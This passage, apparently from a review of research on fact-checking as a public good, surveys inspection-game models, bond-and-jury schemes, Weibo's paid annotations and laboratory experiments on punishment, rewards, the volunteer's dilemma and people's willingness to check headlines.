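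The same reasoning applies to the fine in the earlier example, where one item in five is false and a check costs a user 1. A moderator now decides whether to inspect each post, which costs her 1 and earns her 20 if the post is false. If all users checked, she would find nothing and stop inspecting, and users would then stop checking. In equilibrium, the moderator must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, which happens when 5 percent of posts are false (0.05 × 20 = 1). Users must be indifferent between checking and not checking, which happens when 0.2 × the chance of an inspection × the fine = 1.

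| Fine | Posts that the moderator inspects | Posts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 25% | 5% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 5% |

About one user in five shares without checking, whatever the size of the fine. A larger fine still helps, because it keeps false posts at the same level with less inspection. To reduce false posts, the platform has to make inspections cheaper or reward them more. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 halves the share of false posts to 2.5 percent.

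The paradox disappears if the platform can commit to a rate of inspection, as the fact-checker in Levkun's model does. If users know that moderators will inspect half of all posts regardless of what they find, any fine above 10 leads every user to check. But the platform must then keep paying for inspections that find nothing, and its managers may be tempted to cut them.

Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute the paradox itself. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, offences and inspections rise and fall in cycles, and the average offence rate is still *k*/*r*. In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates some of the behaviours, and the penalty affects which ones survive. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half the citizens offending and half the inspectors inspecting. For a given gain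 from offending, offences almost always died out if the penalty was either very large or only slightly larger than the gain. Offences were most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

A very large penalty works because people copy others with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs, divided by the largest difference available to anyone, citizen or inspector. A huge penalty makes the inspectors' own gains and losses relatively small, so they hardly change their behaviour while offenders quickly give up. With a very light penalty, offending is worthwhile unless nearly all inspectors inspect, so inspection rises until almost all of them do. Chance can then easily eliminate the few who don't, and offences gradually die out.

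When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the penalty again makes no difference. If offences start out more common than *k*/*r*, inspectors soon learn to inspect and offences disappear. If they start out rarer, inspectors soon stop inspecting and eventually everyone offends.

These results show that the equilibrium can poorly predict behaviour in small groups, but they are weak evidence in favour of heavy fines on a platform. In the model, a behaviour that has died out can never return, because people only copy one another. Real moderators who had stopped inspecting would presumably start again once falsehoods became common, which would bring back the cycles around the same average.

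Larger models of misinformation policy can avoid the paradox by giving the authorities different incentives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, model a regulator, companies that generate content with AI, and users who decide whether to rely on it. A company does better by producing accurate information if

*y* × (market return + reputation loss) + *z* × (reward + fine) > cost of accuracy,

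where *y* is the share of users who rely on its content and *z* is the chance that the regulator is active. If accuracy costs 10, half of users rely on the content, the return and the reputation loss total 12, and the regulator is active half the time, the reward and the fine must together exceed 8.

A larger fine never makes this regulator less active. Its gain from regulating doesn't depend on how many offenders it catches, and it becomes more willing to act when accurate information is common. Regulators who have to justify their budgets by the number of cases they bring would be closer to the inspection game. Li and colleagues conclude that regulation and market incentives must work together, but in the condition above the two add up, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. The penalties fall on producers of falsehoods. Users choose whether to rely on information, but they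 cannot check it in the model.

*Evolutionary dynamics of a four-stakeholder ecosystem for misinformation governance on short-video platforms* (Song and Song, 2026) includes verification by the media in its four-party model. With its baseline values, the model has one stable outcome, in which platforms moderate actively, users question what they see, media publish without verifying and the government supervises loosely. When platforms moderate actively, media earn the same revenue whether or not they verify, but verifying costs more. They could then be penalized only under strict supervision, which costs the government more than it gains. Media therefore have no reason to verify, and each user does the work of assessing the information herself.

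### Paying checkers from what spreaders lose

The inspection paradox depends on the inspector's reward staying the same when the fine rises. If the fine goes to the person who caught the falsehood, a larger fine also attracts more inspection. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a scheme, which nobody has yet tested.

1. An author may put up a bond to guarantee a claim.
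2. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it by putting up an equal bond.
3. A jury decides who is right. The winner keeps their own bond and takes part of the loser's, and the jurors share the rest.

Suppose the bond is 100, a winning challenger receives 80 of it, and checking a claim costs 10. If the jury is always right, checking bonded claims is profitable on average when more than 12.5 percent of them are false, since 0.125 × 80 = 10. Doubling the bond lowers this threshold to 6.25 percent, so larger penalties can now reduce falsehood. If the jury wrongly rejects one valid challenge in ten, the challenger sometimes loses her own bond, and the threshold for a bond of 100 rises to about 16 percent.

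The jurors could also free-ride, by voting without reading the evidence. Each must therefore pay a deposit and write an assessment, which randomly chosen users rate. Jurors lose the deposit if they don't vote or if most raters consider their assessment poor. This makes the jurors' effort visible, but it depends on raters who read carefully, and they could free-ride too. The bond also has no effect on authors who choose not to post one, and these probably include most people who spread falsehoods deliberately.

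The Chinese social network Weibo has used a simpler version since May 2025, which Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*. Users can attach corrections or context to other people's posts. Weibo pays between 5 and 50 yuan for an eligible annotation and can also give its author advertising revenue from the misleading post, so correcting the most profitable falsehoods can bring the largest rewards. Users don't have to finance or run the punishment themselves because Weibo's staff decide which annotations to approve.

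Weibo rewards only the first annotation it approves on each post. This limits its spending but may duplicate work. If people cannot see who else is checking and all have an equal chance of finishing first, a reward worth ten times the cost of a check could attract up to ten people to the same post, as Ehsanfar and Mansouri's pool of 5 attracts ten volunteers. Nine of them would earn nothing, while less profitable posts might get no checker.

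Lin and colleagues estimate that users wrote about 140 percent more annotations in the 90 days after the payments began than they otherwise would have, but the number displayed beside posts did not clearly increase. The comparison relies on a forecast from earlier trends, without a control group, and the researchers could see only which annotations were on display when they collected the data. The result still casts doubt on models in which every check reaches the public, because a platform that pays for more checks must also be able to review and publish them.

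## Laboratory evidence on what sustains contributions to public goods

The models of reward and punishment assume that people calculate their own advantage or copy whoever is doing well. Experimenters observe what people actually do by having small groups, usually of students, play the 20-unit game or a similar one for money. The players don't check claims, but they face the same temptation to leave the work to others.

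### Contributions with and without punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they could not. Some students played with the same three people throughout, while others joined a new group every round. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had given and could then assign up to ten points to any of them. Each point took away 10 percent of the recipient's income for the round. The punisher paid 1 token to assign one point and 30 tokens to assign ten.

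| Average contribution in the last round, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In groups whose members stayed the same, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped in the first round in which players could punish, before anyone had been punished, and dropped as soon as the option was removed.

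These players punished strangers they were unlikely to meet again, which selfish players would never do because only the stranger's next group could benefit. They punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the average of the rest of the group. Fehr and Gächter think that free-riding makes contributors angry and that this anger makes the threat of punishment believable. They repeated the test in 2002 with 240 people, none of whom met the same person twice. *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2009) describes how contributions again fell without punishment and rose with it.

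Contributions commonly decline without punishment. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 similar experiments in which players gave 40 to 60 percent of their money in the early rounds, but 73 percent of them gave nothing in the last. Many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. If they give slightly less than the people around them, contributions can fall over time. In a group where everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, a first contribution of 10 tokens shrinks to 1.3 by the tenth round.

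In the basic game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free-rider only by giving less, which also hurts the people who contributed. Punishment lets her penalize only the free-rider.

### Whether punishment pays for itself

Punishment takes money from both the punisher and the punished, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. The outcome depends partly on how long the group stays together. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) reports that Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) found that punishment clearly benefits groups that play for 50 rounds. Once players expect punishment, the threat alone keeps contributions up, and they seldom have to pay to punish anyone. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* adds that average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players could punish without fear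 of consequences.

Those 50-round groups were compared with groups that had no help. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit compared punishment with an appeal to contribute. Students played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four. Members of some groups could then punish each other, while in other groups the experimenter read out a message asking everyone to give all their tokens and explaining that this would double everyone's money. Each player earned 1 New Zealand dollar per round if everyone gave everything and 50 cents if nobody gave anything. The table shows earnings in groups that stayed together for 20 more rounds.

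| | Average | First round after the change | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.75 |
| Message every four rounds | $0.82 | $0.97 | $0.62 |
| Message, with an unexpected fresh start after 12 rounds | $0.90 | $0.91 | $0.70 |

The appeal worked immediately and then wore off, even though the experimenter kept repeating it. Punishment lowered earnings at first and took time to raise them. It would presumably do better than the appeal over a long enough period. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit did not try a fresh start with punishment, which might have improved its results too. A platform that asks its users to check before sharing should probably expect its best results in the first week.

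Rewards can also sustain contributions. In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had 192 people play a public goods game in groups of four for 50 rounds, without telling them when it would end. After each round, players in some groups could punish each other, some could reward each other, some could do either, and some could do neither. Contributions stayed high or rose in the first three sets of groups but declined in the last.

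The groups that could reward earned more than those that could only punish, partly because the experiment made each reward worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. Relative to the most they could have earned, the two kinds of group did equally well. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can motivate people as well as punishments do, but the extra income depends on rewards being worth more than they cost. Thanking someone for a useful fact-check can create this kind of gain because it takes a few seconds and may please her a good deal, while a cash bounty only moves money from one person to another.

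When players in Rand and colleagues' experiment could both reward and punish each other, groups with a stronger tendency to reward high contributors also contributed more, but a stronger tendency to punish low contributors made no difference. These tendencies were not randomly assigned, so the groups that rewarded more may simply have had more generous members.

The effectiveness of rewards also depended on players recognising each other from one round to the next, so that they could return favours. Rand and colleagues note that earlier experiments, which shuffled players' labels every round, had found rewards largely ineffective. Regular members of a group chat can build up this kind of goodwill more easily than strangers who meet once under a viral post.

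When people can identify who punished them, they can take revenge. Fehr and Gächter prevented this by hiding who had punished whom. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have more ways to punish.

Given the choice, people may prefer a group that allows punishment. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose before each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Most began in the group without sanctions, but they could see that others were earning more and gradually moved. In *Punish or Perish?*, Giberson (2006) quotes the researchers' summary that the group without sanctions ended up "fully depopulated". This is some support for models in which people copy success, but weaker support for punishment itself, because members of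 the sanctioning group could also reward each other.

### Punishment that does harm

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and each token spent on punishing someone took three from that person. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

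| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some the effect was only weakly significant, and made no clear difference in the other five. Students in all the cities punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens, and cities with more of it had lower contributions.

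Revenge partly explains antisocial punishment, the punishment of high contributors. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that high contributors had, and those who had just been punished were more likely to punish high contributors in return. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents found tax evasion and fare-dodging easier to justify.

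Sixteen groups of students are a small sample of the world's societies, and causation may run both ways between low contributions and the punishment of contributors. In cities where students gave less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had experienced it, they went on to punish contributors more. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about leaving users to enforce checking, since a chat member who keeps asking for sources may annoy people more than one who forwards rumours.

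Peer punishment can also enforce a rule that benefits nobody. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) set the return on each unit contributed at 0.2 for each of four players, instead of the usual 0.4, so the group lost a fifth of a unit for every unit contributed. Players gave an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 with it. The higher contributions meant that each player lost an extra 10.8 units over the whole game, not counting the cost of punishment.

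The researchers then described the game to other people and paid them for guessing how most of the others would rate the appropriateness of each contribution. More than half said that giving nothing was very inappropriate, although it was the best thing a player could do for the group. People seem to have carried over a rule about doing one's share from situations where it makes sense. The same could happen with claims that one check would settle. If members of the chat scolded everyone who had not rung the water company, all ten would call and nine of the calls would be wasted.

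### Getting enough people to punish

Contributors who leave punishment to others are second-order free-riders, and some theorists conclude that a punishment fund can survive only if it penalises them. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) tested which free-riders such a fund should punish first. Groups of four played the 20-unit game for 15 rounds. In each round, they received nine more tokens, which they could keep or pay into the fund. In the first experiment, each token paid into the fund reduced the target's holdings by one token.

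| Whom the fund punished | Payments into the fund | Contributions to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| Low contributors only | Low | Low |
| Low contributors, then people who had not paid in | Low | Low |
| People who had not paid in, then low contributors | High | High |
| People who had not paid in only | High | Low |

Punishing non-payers first filled the fund and left enough money to punish low contributors to the public good as well. Although the fund was meant to raise contributions, punishing low contributors first used up its money before it reached the non-payers, so they had little reason to start paying. If the fund punished only non-payers, players financed an enforcement system that did nothing for the public good.

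Punishing non-payers first, the successful order, did not make groups richer than the two orders that put low contributors first. Members kept paying into the fund after everyone was contributing fully, a disadvantage theorists had expected. In a second experiment, each token in the fund took three from its target. The fund could then punish both kinds of free-rider, so the order no longer mattered, though a fund that ignored non-payers still did worse. A fact-checkers' association with little money might therefore do well to collect unpaid subscriptions before it disciplines careless members.

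Without a fund, several people may have to punish the same free-rider. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied groups of ten in which each player could give up to 50 cents per round. The experimenters doubled the total and shared it equally, so a player who kept her 50 cents ended up 40 cents better off than if she had given it. Each player who chose to punish fined every low contributor 10 cents. It took four punishers to cancel the gain from free-riding, much as some fact-checking verdicts need a minimum number of checkers.

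Baum and Richerson tested whether groups could develop a habit of punishing and pass it on. Groups took part in succession, and each new group either received written advice from the previous one or included some of its members. The amount of punishment depended on its price.

| Cost to each punisher per round | Average number of punishers in the last three groups |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| 1 cent | 4.2 |
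| 2 cents | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | 2.6 |

At 1 cent, punishing almost completely stopped in all four series of groups, then revived and settled at between four and five people, which was just enough. Perhaps free-riding had to occur in each series before its members saw the point of paying to prevent it.

Even at the higher prices, punishment was worth paying for as a group. A player who withheld 50 cents cost the group 50 cents overall, because the experimenters would have doubled her money to a dollar. Four punishers paying 5 cents each would spend only 20 cents to deter her. But each of them would rather someone else paid, and this seems to have been enough to stop punishment from working. When punishment was free, eight people fining every offender took more money than was needed, and some of these groups earned less than groups that paid 1 cent to punish.

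Baum and Richerson ran only one to three series for each combination of price and method of passing on the habit. Players could also send each other anonymous messages, which raise contributions on their own. The experiment is therefore better evidence on how price affects punishment than on how much punishment affects contributions. Reporting a post with a button is close to the 1-cent case, but writing a careful public correction probably isn't.

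### When one volunteer is enough

Checking a single claim is more like the volunteer's dilemma than like these games. Diekmann's equilibrium predicts that larger groups will be less likely to have at least one volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith tested this in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) by varying group size. As predicted, each person volunteered less often in larger groups, but contrary to the prediction, those groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

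Their explanation is that people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the two options are nearly equal. Suppose again that checking costs 1 and not knowing costs 5. Suppose also that a person is equally likely to check or wait when both are equally good, and that each unit by which one option is better multiplies the odds of choosing it by 7.4.

| People in the group | Chance that nobody checks in Diekmann's equilibrium | Chance that a given person checks, with mistakes | Chance that nobody checks, with mistakes |
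|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 71% | 8% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% | 6% |
| 100 | nearly 20% | 12% | practically 0% |

In the group of 100, somebody is almost certain to check, so anyone else who checks wastes 1. About one person in eight checks anyway, which produces about a dozen checks. The pair does worse than in Diekmann's equilibrium because each person's mistakes matter more when only one other person can make up for them.

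If the stakes were ten times higher, mistakes in this model would be much rarer and the results would come closer to Diekmann's. Laboratory stakes are only a few coins, so the finding may carry over to a rumour that takes twenty minutes to check, but it is weaker evidence about one that takes a month.

Another possibility is that some people like to be the one who helps, as Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo found. If volunteers act on impulse, any large audience for a claim will include some, but if volunteering depends on this preference, a claim may go unchecked when it circulates only among people who lack it.

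Psychologists call the individual part of this result the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Campos-Mercade argues in *The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect* (2021) that the game can account for it. The victim may still get help even if each bystander is unlikely to give it. Likewise, a claim can still be checked when only one reader in a thousand checks it.

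### Whether giving spreads through a network

If conditional cooperators respond to their neighbours, contributions might last longer in tightly knit networks, where generous people can encourage one another. Suri and Watts tested this online in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (2010), with 24 players at a time. Each player had five neighbours and shared the returns from her contributions with them. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six to random links. Over 23 games, the shape of the network made no significant difference to contributions, which declined at about the same rate in every network.

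The players were nevertheless conditional cooperators. In another 30 games, Suri and Watts secretly replaced four people with computer players who always gave everything or always gave nothing. Generous computer players raised their neighbours' contributions, and selfish ones lowered them. Links between a computer player's neighbours made those neighbours behave more alike, but this reinforced free-riding as much as giving, so tightly knit networks did not raise contributions overall.

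In 20 further games, the researchers placed the generous computer players in pairs. People with two of these players as neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, probably because having two generous neighbours made free-riding more tempting. People two steps away gave slightly less than they would have without any computer players.

Fowler and Christakis had reached a different conclusion using data from Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment. Players in that experiment changed groups every round, so the researchers could trace who had met whom. In the game without punishment, each extra unit a player gave led the people who saw it to give another 0.19 units each in the next round, with new partners. People who met those partners later gave another 0.07 units. In the game with punishment, the effect appeared to reach a third step. Fowler and Christakis estimate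 that one extra unit in the first round led others to give three more over the game.

The direct effect is convincing because the experimenters assigned the groups at random, but the longer chains are less convincing. In the game with punishment, each player passed on about 18 percent of what she saw. If influence travelled only from person to person at that rate, less than 1 percent would remain after three steps, but the estimate is 6 percent. The total of three units also includes only statistically significant effects, which probably exaggerates it, since estimates inflated by chance are more likely to be significant.

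The two experiments also differed in whether players stayed with the generous people they had met. In the 2002 experiment, a player who had formed a good impression of a generous person took it to a new group, where she could no longer exploit that person. In the online games, she stayed next to that person and could benefit from their contributions without making her own. Fact-checking on a platform resembles both situations, since users follow the same accounts for years but also come across strangers.

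Neither result tests the models in which the shape of a network decides who checks, because one player's contribution here does not replace another's.

Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020), in *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, also found that the type of network hardly affected whether people took part. Each of the 596 students in the experiment belonged to several overlapping groups with separate pots. When the rules split a player's contribution equally among all her pots, about half of the players took part in a given round. When players could choose where their money went, more than 80 percent took part, starting in the first round.

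Participants tended to put more into pots that had paid well the round before. This tendency may help projects that let volunteers pick which claims to check. It could also leave some claims unchecked if volunteers all prefer those where a check brings attention.

### What players know that checkers often don't

Players in most of these experiments can see exactly what everyone gave. With fact-checking, other people rarely see the check itself. They see only the post that follows, and may misjudge whether the claim was checked. In Baum and Richerson's game, four punishers are enough because they recognise every free-rider. If each punisher recognised a free-rider only half the time, it would take eight. If each also fined one honest contributor in ten by mistake, it would take ten, which is more than the nine other members in a group of ten.

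The experimenters also fix the value of a contribution and tell everyone what it is. Members of a chat, by contrast, may disagree about whether the tap-water rumour is worth twenty minutes, or whether the person who looked into it reached the right answer. When a student in Athens fined someone who had given everything, Herrmann and colleagues could classify this as antisocial punishment because the rules made clear who had helped the group. An attack on a fact-checker is harder to classify because the attacker may sincerely believe that the verdict is false.

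Finally, players know how many others are in the game. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even people who changed groups every round knew this, but punishment still raised their contributions only to 12.3 tokens, compared with 18.2 for people who stayed together. Someone who reads a viral post usually doesn't know whether ten people or ten million have seen it, or whether one of them has already started checking it.

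## Experiments on whether people check claims when others could

In other experiments, which come closer to fact-checking, people judge headlines, posts or one another's reputations, and researchers record how often they ask for a check or pay for one. Some of these studies find that people check less when others are present than when they are alone. Free-riding could explain this, but so could other causes.

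### Checking alone and in company

Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar ran eight online experiments for *Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking* (2017). In the first, 175 people read 36 headlines on a simulated news site, knowing that some were false. They could mark each headline as true or false, or flag it for fact-checking. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News*, correct answers earned points that the researchers later converted into small payments.

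Half of the participants saw only their own username on the screen. The others also saw the names of 102 people who were supposedly logged on at the same time, and they flagged fewer headlines. The names contained no information about which headlines were true. Participants who saw them greatly underestimated how much the presence of others would influence them.

Columbia Business School's *Fake News More Likely to Thrive Online Due to Lowered Fact-Checking* reports that participants in the eight experiments flagged about 35 percent fewer statements when they believed they were in a group. The drop is much larger in the volunteer's dilemma, where a person alone always checks and a member of a group of 100 hardly ever does.

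Even if each member of a crowd flags a third less than they would alone, the crowd still flags far more in total than one person does. In one of the experiments, people in a group flagged 11 percent of the time when they believed their flags were anonymous. If 103 people each flagged 11 percent of headlines at random, fewer than one headline in 100,000 would go unflagged. But readers don't flag at random, and a falsehood that looks plausible to one probably looks plausible to most. Even so, lower vigilance in a crowd should do the most harm when readers don't share what they find.

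Flagging is also easier than checking, since participants only had to request a later check and did not have to look anything up. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people's suspicion of claims than about their willingness to check them.

### Whether the drop is free-riding

Jun and her colleagues considered three explanations. People in a group may leave the effort to others, they may follow a social norm of taking others at their word, or they may feel safer in a crowd and become less vigilant. The researchers concluded that their evidence mostly favoured the last explanation.

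The best evidence against free-riding comes from an experiment in which participants were told that each would work and earn money independently. Flagging still fell when other people seemed to be present, even though participants had no reason to expect anyone else's check to help them.

Columbia Business School's *Fake News Finds Fertile Ground Online* reports another experiment, in which flagging rose from 11 to 18 percent when participants believed that the group would see their flags. This counts against politeness as the reason people held back, because an audience should have made polite participants more reluctant to flag. It does not rule out loafing, because loafers also have more reason to work when others can see how much they do.

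The researchers also tried to raise vigilance directly, by having people think about their duties and responsibilities outside the task. In a group setting, people who did this exercise flagged nearly twice as many statements as those who did not. The exercise might increase flagging regardless of what had reduced it, so this result is weaker evidence than that from the experiment with independent pay.

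*Moderating (Mis)information*, by Meyer, Mukherjee and Rentschler, cites the study as showing that people check less when they believe others may do it. That goes further than the data, which, as Columbia Business School notes, do not directly show that participants expected somebody else to look out for falsehoods. Participants may have been following a habit from places where other people do check, as the players in Abbink and colleagues' game seem to have followed a rule from elsewhere about doing one's share.

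The two explanations suggest different remedies. A free-rider who learns that nobody else is checking has a reason to start. Someone who merely feels safe in a crowd may need a reminder to be careful, and learning that nobody else is checking might or might not serve as one.

A later experiment with 371 people repeated the original comparison and added a version that showed the same headlines as Facebook posts. On the news site, seeing other people's names again reduced flagging. In the Facebook format, participants flagged few headlines whether or not names appeared. The Facebook layout seems to have been enough to make participants feel that other people were present, so hiding other readers' names would probably not make Facebook users more careful. The experiment is a useful replication, but the same team ran it.

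Politics affected what participants believed more than what they flagged. In one experiment, Democrats rated liberal candidates' statements as more true, and Republicans did the same for a conservative candidate's. Members of both parties still flagged fewer political statements in a group than alone. HealthDay's *You're Less Apt to Fact-Check Fake News When It's on Social Media* (2017) notes that checking less on Facebook does not necessarily mean believing more.

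### What a check is worth to one person

A free-rider skips checks that she would have made if nobody else could make them. To measure free-riding, researchers therefore need to know how much people check purely for their own benefit. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated entirely true or entirely false. Some participants could press a button to reveal the correct answer for up to nine items. Nobody else saw the result, so they were checking only for themselves.

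Everyone received $3. Some also earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| | No checks available | Up to nine checks |
|---|---|---|
| $3 only | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| $3 plus 20 cents per correct answer | 54.2% | 72.5% |

The bonus did not increase checking. Participants checked 40.1 percent of items without it and 38.8 percent with it. For someone who would otherwise be right 54 percent of the time, a check adds 46 percentage points, which is worth about 9 cents with this bonus. The researchers later raised the bonus to $1, which made a check worth about 46 cents, and again found no significant increase.

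The researchers conclude that money does not promote fact-checking. But the limit of nine checks left little room for an increase, because participants without a bonus already checked an average of 40 percent of the 18 items, or just over seven. A fairer test would allow a check on every item and make each check take some time. Still, it is surprising that participants left any checks unused when each took only a click. If those with the $1 bonus also left two unused, they each gave up about 90 cents.

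Bodishtianu and colleagues compared three theories of why people check.

- According to the value-of-information theory, people check when the answer would improve a decision that matters to them.
- The limited-attention theory holds that people cannot examine everything. They check items that seem important, and skip those that look easy or familiar.
- The motivated-reasoning theory predicts that people check claims they would like to prove wrong.

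The researchers found most support for limited attention. Participants were about 22 percentage points less likely to check an item they had heard of before. The chance of a check fell by about 10 points with each step up the scale for how easy an item was to judge, and rose by about 3 points with each step up the scale for social importance. Personal interest in the subject made no clear difference.

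However, some of these results also fit the value-of-information theory. A participant who thinks an item is easy resembles the confident believer in Cheredina and Lukyanov's calculation, and she would be right to skip the check if her confidence were justified. Such confidence often seems to have been unjustified, since people were hardly more accurate about items they found easy or familiar. They may have valued information correctly given what they thought they knew, but overestimated how much they knew. This would not explain why the bonus had no effect.

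The same overconfidence may explain why checks did not improve accuracy more. Participants without a bonus scored 72 percent. They would have scored the same if they had picked their seven items at random, believed every answer they received, and judged the rest as well as people who had no checks. Their choice of what to check therefore seems to have added almost nothing to their accuracy.

To test whether familiarity reduces checking, the researchers invited participants back about 16 months later, and 111 of them judged nine old items and nine new ones. Familiarity with an item lowered the chance that they checked it by 15 percentage points. But at the end of the original experiment, everyone had been given the correct answers and links to explanations. People who remembered an answer had no need to check it again, so some of the drop may have been sensible. A cleaner test would show people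 an item in advance without revealing whether it was true.

If familiarity does discourage checking, it creates a problem that resembles free-riding. A rumour that has been around for a week is familiar to many people who have never seen anyone check it. They become less likely to check it themselves, even though they aren't relying on anyone else to do so.

The evidence for motivated reasoning was mixed. Democrats were about 9 percentage points more likely to check items that favoured the Republican side, but Republicans showed no such pattern with items that favoured Democrats. Only 18 percent of participants were Republicans, and only about 60 of them could use the button, so the study could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

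Participants also checked more when they intended to discuss an item with family or friends, by about 4 percentage points for each step on the scale. Intending to repost it on social media made no clear difference. People may care more about misleading someone they know, or about looking foolish in front of them. Either motive would make a member of a small group chat more willing to check than a stranger reading a viral post.

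### A check that informs the whole group

Meyer and colleagues designed a laboratory platform on which one reader's check is a public good. In March 2020, 180 students at Georgia State University took part in groups of five. They played two stages of 17 or 18 rounds, with new groups for the second stage.

1. The computer picked brown or purple at random, without telling anyone which.
2. Each member could buy up to nine units of information. One unit gave her a private report that was right 55 percent of the time, and each further unit added 5 percentage points.
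3. Members chose whom to follow. They could then post how many units they had bought and which colour their report had shown, and could lie about both.
4. Readers or the computer checked some of the posts. A check was always correct, and everyone who could see the post saw the result.
5. The group voted for brown or purple by majority.

If the vote matched the computer's colour, each member earned 50 francs, the experiment's currency. Each also had a partisan interest, a number *p* between 0 and 100, which she kept for the whole stage. She earned *p* francs if the group voted brown and 100 − *p* if it voted purple, whichever colour was correct. A member with a *p* of 90 earns 90 francs from a wrong vote for brown but only 60 from a correct vote for purple, so she will vote brown whatever she learns and would like the others to do the same. About half of the members had interests strong enough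 to outweigh the 50 francs for a correct vote.

The comparison figures come from an earlier set of sessions in the same laboratory. *Social Media, Misinformation, and Voting Decisions*, by Mukherjee and Rentschler, compares how groups did with no platform, with a platform that allowed only true posts, and with one that allowed lies. Members shared over 90 percent of the information they bought when they had to be truthful, but shared only half of it accurately when they could lie.

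Meyer and colleagues report that 41 percent of posts in these unmoderated groups contained misinformation, while Mukherjee and Rentschler give 47 percent in their own text. Members with stronger partisan interests were more likely to post falsehoods. Groups whose members could lie made worse decisions than groups with no platform, even though they bought more information. This was mainly because members followed fewer people, an average of 3.35 out of a possible four, compared with 3.75 when posts had to be true. By unfollowing others, they avoided some lies but also missed honest reports.

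The researchers then tried three ways of checking posts. In the first, readers could pay 5 francs, about 3 cents, to check any post they saw. In the second, the computer checked each post with a probability of 20 percent, at no cost to the group. In the third, both kinds of check were available. The table compares each with the unmoderated platform.

| | False posts | Group decisions | Total earnings |
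|---|---|---|---|
| Peer checks | Fewer | Better | Higher |
| Platform checks | Fewer | No clear change | Higher only with extra scrutiny of offenders |
| Both | Fewest | Better | Higher |

Using both kinds of check cut the share of false posts by 22 percentage points, or about half. With peer checks, decisions and earnings were statistically indistinguishable from those in groups where nobody could lie, even after subtracting what readers paid for the checks. Members also followed more people under every policy than they did on the unmoderated platform, so checking helped honest reports reach more voters.

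The evidence that peer checks work better than platform checks is weaker. Only 12 groups played under each policy, and the main tests treat every round as a separate observation, although rounds played by the same group are related. When the researchers allowed for this, the quality of decisions did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. Platform checks with ordinary flagging did worse only after a further adjustment for how much information the groups had bought.

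The result is still encouraging for a public good that depends on individual payments. A correct decision pays each of the five members 50 francs, or 250 francs in all. Leaving partisan interests aside, a 5-franc check therefore benefits the group if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 2 percentage points. A reader who considers only her own payoff needs an increase of more than 10 points, so she would not buy a check that raises the chance by between 2 and 10 points, even though the group would benefit.

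### How often readers paid, and why

Meyer and colleagues say that the rate of checking was similar under all their policies. The computer checked 20 percent of posts on its own, and close to 30 percent when it also followed up on offenders, so readers with peer checks probably checked roughly a fifth to a third of posts together. If everyone followed everyone and the four readers of each post decided independently, a total of 20 to 30 percent would mean that each reader checked between 5 and 9 percent of the posts she saw.

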